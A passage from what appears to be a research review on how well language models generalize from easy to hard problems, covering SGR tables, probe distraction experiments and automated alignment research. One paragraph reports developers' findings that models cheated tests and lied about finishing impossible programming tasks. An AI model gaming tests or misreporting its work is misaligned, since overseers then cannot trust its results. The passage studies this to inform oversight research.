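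SGR can also fall when training on easy examples instead of hard ones loses little. If a model gained only a point from hard examples, the loss would be at most a point, as long as easy training did not lower its score.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* leaves out the hard-trained scores, so readers can't calculate any of these measures directly from it. If studies published all three accuracies for every model size, readers could calculate SGR, the remaining gap and the error ratio themselves.

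## Whether the distance between easy and hard grows as models improve

The size studies have another weakness, which a better measure wouldn't fix. They train every model on the same easy problems and test it on the same hard ones, but in practice the hard problems change as models improve. Once a model reliably answers college physics questions, its developer no longer needs labels for them and starts to care about research problems. The people who write the labels probably don't improve as fast, so the difference in difficulty between the problems they can label and the problems that matter grows. A larger model could then transfer better from easy problems to any given hard problem, but still recover less of the supervision gap on the problems its developer cares about.

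### Size and distance as separate variables

SGR can depend on both model size and distance, meaning how much harder the test problems are than the training problems. The table breaks down results by both. The percentages are SGRs for Llama-2 models with ten examples in the prompt. The last column comes from *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, which found mostly small gains and some losses at long distances in models of up to 14 billion parameters. It doesn't report the scores needed to calculate an SGR.

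| Model size | High school to college | Eighth grade to college | Third grade to college | Easiest tenth to hardest tenth (model difficulty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b | 110% | No test | No test | Tested, no SGR |
| 13–14b | 75% | No test | No test | Tested, no SGR |
| 70b | 98% | 74% | 57% | No test |
| Frontier models of 2026 | No test | No test | No test | No test |

The flat result comes from reading down the first column. If the distance between easy and hard problems grows as models improve, the relevant comparison is diagonal, from small models at short distances to large models at long ones. In this table, the share would fall from 110% at the top left to 57% for the 70b model trained on third-grade questions. Both numbers are imprecise, but the example shows how the share could be flat in every column and still fall in practice.

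Filling in the empty cells for the smaller models would show whether size makes up for the distance between easy and hard problems. If a 7b model recovered only 20% after third-grade training, the 70b model's 57% would suggest that size helps. If the 7b model also recovered 57%, size wouldn't help at all. The experiment would be easy to run, since the questions and the models are public.

Burns and colleagues varied both the difficulty cutoff and the model size in their chess experiment, but they don't report SGR for each combination, so their results can't fill the table either.

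### Third-grade science and college questions

Hase and colleagues increased the distance between easy and hard by keeping the college test and replacing the high-school examples in the prompt with eighth-grade or third-grade science questions. The table shows the results for Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7b, with SGR and the remaining gap calculated from the published accuracies.

| Training examples | Llama accuracy | SGR | Remaining gap | Mixtral accuracy | SGR | Remaining gap |
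|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 0% | 5.3 | 48.6 | 0% | 6.6 |
| Third grade | 51.3 | 57% | 2.3 | 52.8 | 64% | 2.4 |
| Eighth grade | 52.2 | 74% | 1.4 | 53.9 | 80% | 1.3 |
| High school | 53.5 | 98% | 0.1 | 55.3 | 102% | −0.1 |
| College | 53.6 | 100% | 0 | 55.2 | 100% | 0 |

The share falls with distance by similar amounts in both models. Hase and colleagues also saw some decline when they trained Llama-2-70b with linear probes and QLoRA. They still find it surprising that third-grade questions help as much as they do, and point out that Burns and colleagues had described generalization from third to twelfth grade as a huge leap.

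Two other models of about the same size, Qwen-72B and the chat version of Llama-2-70b, hardly declined. They scored less than a point lower with third-grade examples than with college examples, and at least as well with eighth-grade examples as with college ones. So the fall to around 60% appears in two of the four models. Averaged over all four, accuracy was 1.4 points lower with third-grade examples than with college examples, and 0.6 points lower with eighth-grade examples.

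These differences are small for a test of 603 questions. If two versions of a model disagree on 10% of the questions, as assumed in the previous section, reliably detecting the 2.3-point gap between third-grade and college training would take about 1,500 questions. Detecting Llama's 0.9-point gap between third-grade and eighth-grade training would take nearly 10,000.

The source of the questions also changes with the distance. The third-grade and eighth-grade questions come from ARC, while the high-school and college questions come from MMLU, so part of the drop from 98% to 74% could come from switching datasets. The drop from 74% to 57% stays within ARC, which makes it the cleaner comparison, but it has the least evidence behind it.

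The 57% may also reflect little generalization. In the control experiment, the trivial questions about soap and cheese gave accuracies of 52.7% for Llama and 53.0% for Mixtral, slightly higher than third-grade science did. By the same scoring, the trivial questions would have an SGR of 81% for Llama and 60% for Mixtral, though the comparison is rough for Llama because its baseline was half a point higher in that run. At the longest distance, the models may therefore have learned little from the examples beyond the format of the test. If so, SGR on a multiple-choice exam would level off above zero as distance grows, because learning the format would raise accuracy even if nothing else transferred.

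Hase and colleagues also tried smaller jumps in difficulty on the other datasets, using examples of medium difficulty. On ARC, easy, medium and hard examples all gave results within 0.2 points of each other. On StrategyQA, models given examples with three reasoning steps scored 67.6%, which closed 1.4 points of the 2.1-point gap between easy and hard examples. On GSM8k, models given examples with four or five steps scored 24.7%, which closed only 1.0 point of a 4.5-point gap.

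The paper correctly concludes that easy examples are only marginally worse than medium ones, but on GSM8k this isn't very reassuring, because raising the difficulty of the training examples hardly helped until they were hard themselves, with six or more steps. This could be noise, since the remaining 3.5 points are about 12 questions. If it isn't, a developer who pays to label slightly harder problems may gain little.

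### Harder test problems instead of easier training problems

All of these experiments increase the distance between training and test problems by making the training problems easier. In practice, the distance would grow because the test problems get harder while people keep labelling roughly what they label now. These two changes may have different effects. A third-grade question about a rolling ball contains very little that could help with college physics, whereas a set of college questions would still provide many useful examples however hard the test became. But a test can become so hard that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, and then training on hard problems won't help either.

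In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on problems at a fixed difficulty of 6, 10 or 14, then tested each model at difficulties from 2 to 20. Training on relatively easy problems improved results on easy test problems but worsened them on harder ones.

The amount of data mattered too. With little data, training on very hard problems also hurt performance, which the researchers attribute to the model learning poorly from so few examples and forgetting earlier abilities. With more data, harder examples began to improve results on harder test problems, while the gains from easy examples stayed limited. If this holds more widely, the ten examples that Hase and colleagues put in a prompt, or the 160 they used for fine-tuning, are unlikely to reveal the full advantage of hard data. The gap that remains at a given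 distance between easy and hard problems could be wider for a developer with many thousands of examples.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more favourable results. It trains models on problems that correspond to graphs with at most 14 nodes and edges in total, and tests them on larger ones. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy on the larger problems, and GRPO did best. The losses in the first study also came from supervised fine-tuning, so the two studies are more compatible than they look. The training method may matter as much as the distance between easy and hard problems.

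The same study also tested whether a model could apply a procedure after the researchers presented it in a different form. The usual methods produced almost no transfer or made the model worse, although a two-stage training schedule helped considerably. A problem can evidently be very different from the training problems without being more complex. Research problems differ from exam questions in more than difficulty, so a developer who extrapolates from third-grade, eighth-grade and high-school questions accounts for only one of the differences.

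### When something other than truth stands out

Canavan and colleagues studied two other ways real problems might differ from easy ones. To train their probe on number comparisons, they recorded the model's activations for each statement with "yes" added at the end and again with "no". They trained the probe to predict from the difference whether the statement was true, then tested it alongside prompting methods and probes trained without labels.

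The first test had Llama 3.1 8b choose between two GSM8k solutions, one of which the researchers marked at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the marked solution's answer. In the others, the marked solution had extra punctuation or used a different tense.

| Feature added to one solution | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with it | More than 10 points |
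| Extra punctuation | At most 5 points |
| Past or future tense | At most 2 points |

The arithmetic problems were equally hard in all three versions, so difficulty doesn't explain the extra losses. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense. They found something similar with comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the predictions matched whether it was toxic about as well as they matched whether it was explicit, or better. The only exception was a method that repeatedly relabels its own prompt examples.

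Training on number comparisons could fail here because those statements contain no distractions, so they don't teach the probe to ignore a professor's opinion. People who label easy problems could add examples in which the professor is wrong. But they can only do that for distractions they have noticed, and they might not notice the important ones on problems beyond their understanding.

The second test used questions that have no answer for the model to know. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8k solutions with political claims, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental, and scored them with Llama 3.1 70b. A good method would give correct solutions a high score, wrong ones a low score, and the political claims something in between. To measure this, the researchers calculated how much of the total variance in the scores came from variation among the mathematics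 scores:

Relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics) / Var(all scores)

A method that treats mathematical and political statements alike gets 50%, and one that gives every political claim the same middling score gets close to 100%. No unsupervised or easy-trained method reached 60%, even though some ranked a correct solution above a wrong one more than 80% of the time. If a method's average scores for mathematics and politics are equal, a result below 60% means that its political scores vary at least two thirds as much as its mathematics scores, so it rates political claims as true or false almost as strongly as mathematical ones.

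A method can get a low result without being overconfident, because the measure also falls when the method gives the two kinds of statement very different average scores. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain the worst results of some unsupervised methods this way in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog summary of the study. Other methods were overconfident, and one marked every politically liberal answer as correct. A probe trained with a middle score for political claims did well, so the model's activations contain enough information to separate the cases, but training that probe requires someone to identify the questions that have no answer.

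The study compares the two model sizes on only one task, spotting malicious computer commands. On that task, the probe trained on easy examples did much better at 70b than at 8b. It is unknown whether a larger model would be less distracted by the professor, or whether a smaller one would be more overconfident about politics.

A political opinion is also an imperfect stand-in for a very hard question, because the hard question has a correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic, and they didn't test fine-tuning or let the model reason before answering. The results are best read as a warning that a method can do well on ordinary benchmarks and fail elsewhere without any visible sign. Canavan and colleagues call these silent failures, which are hardest to rule out on problems without reliable labels.

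### Transfer that nobody can check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute turn this into a more general argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They examine the plan to have AI agents do the research on making later AI systems safe. Much of that research consists of what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is being honest.

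If people can't reliably judge an agent's work on a task, training it on their feedback would teach it to produce what they approve of, including their mistakes. The alternative is to train it on an easier, related task that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the ability carries over. But nobody can directly measure whether it does, because that would require reliable judgments of the agent's work on the original task.

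Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as agents become more capable, because such agents can design more elaborate experiments, which are harder to evaluate, and have more ways to misbehave. They also worry that the agents' errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They cite model developers' reports on impossible programming tasks as evidence that hard tasks already bring out misleading behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

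Part of this worry applies less to training on easy problems. Rewarding answers that look right to people pushes models toward convincing errors. But if the labels cover only problems that people can actually check, answers that look right are mostly right. It is still hard to confirm that the training transfers to hard problems, since a model can fail on them for other reasons.

Bowkis and colleagues think the problem could be solved by understanding generalization well enough to predict it, or by getting better at evaluating the hard task, for instance by splitting it into parts that people can judge. They doubt that existing methods for this are enough, because some parts still require difficult judgements and the uncertainties in different parts are related. For example, ten papers that rest on the same mistaken assumption shouldn't count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

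### Problems that experts can check

The same paper offers the best reply to the argument, which is that researchers can study problems that domain experts can judge and non-experts can't. The non-experts stand in for humans supervising a superhuman model, and the experts then check how well the training worked. To study easy-to-hard generalization this way, researchers would train one model on the problems that non-experts understand well enough to label, and another on hard problems labeled by experts. The difference in performance between the two models would be the remaining gap.

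The science-exam experiments already resemble this, with high-school questions as the easy problems and college questions as the hard ones, but they don't vary the distance enough. If researchers measured SGR for several gaps between non-experts and experts, in several fields and with several model sizes, they could check whether results at short distances predict those at longer ones. A curve that had repeatedly predicted the next step would be decent evidence about one more step, beyond the experts themselves, where there is no direct measurement. It wouldn't be proof, but people make most forecasts this way. It would be weaker evidence about problems of a different kind.

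Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing models on research completed after their training data ends. The answers are known, but the model can't have memorized them. Less of this research is available for newer, more capable models, so the frontier models that matter most would have the fewest test problems.

Expert checks are less reliable on fuzzy tasks than on exams. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety proposals was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and the final set of 92 pairs includes only labels in which they reported strong confidence. Even so, the estimated agreement between humans was 77%. The AI model Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on that score is about ±10 points. An experiment comparing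 easy and hard training would have to detect a difference of a few points, so it would need far more pairs.

Some evidence suggests that the limit of what people can check also moves. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a forum post from August 2026, describes asking 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two programs debate what digit an image shows. The author wrote a list of 14 requirements for a correct reproduction. The list was of little use for grading the earliest attempts, which were too far off, but it separated better attempts from worse ones once models began to produce partial solutions. The author thinks a task may look uncheckable today partly because current models are bad at it.

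This is a fair point about measuring progress, but it doesn't show that people can check harder things than before, because the original experiment was already published and someone who understood it could have written the checklist in 2023. The attempts also show that as better models made the checklist more useful, their remaining mistakes became easier to overlook. GPT-3's code was obviously muddled, whereas the versions by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but contained errors as small as a missing minus sign, which made the two debaters cooperate when they should have competed.

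### No direct comparison in frontier models

No published study appears to compare training on easy problems with training on hard ones in a frontier model from 2026, whatever the gap in difficulty. The closest studies are Wen and colleagues' trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which used a weak model's faulty labels, and *TASTE*, which trains no models and only measures how well finished ones judge proposals.

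Outside researchers could run the prompting version of the experiment on a finished model, since it takes only three prompts per question. It probably wouldn't show much, because such models often gain almost nothing from a few examples, which makes SGR meaningless. Fine-tuning a pretrained version would be more informative. Only the developers can easily do that for closed models, but some open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have a pretrained version that others have already evaluated.

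Getting suitable questions would be harder. Thousands would be needed, with reliable expert labels at several levels, and they would have to be hard enough that the model doesn't already answer nearly all of them correctly. The 668 questions that passed the checks of *Humanity's Last Exam* unchanged are hard enough for many models, but they only slightly outnumber the 603 college questions that proved too few for Llama-2.
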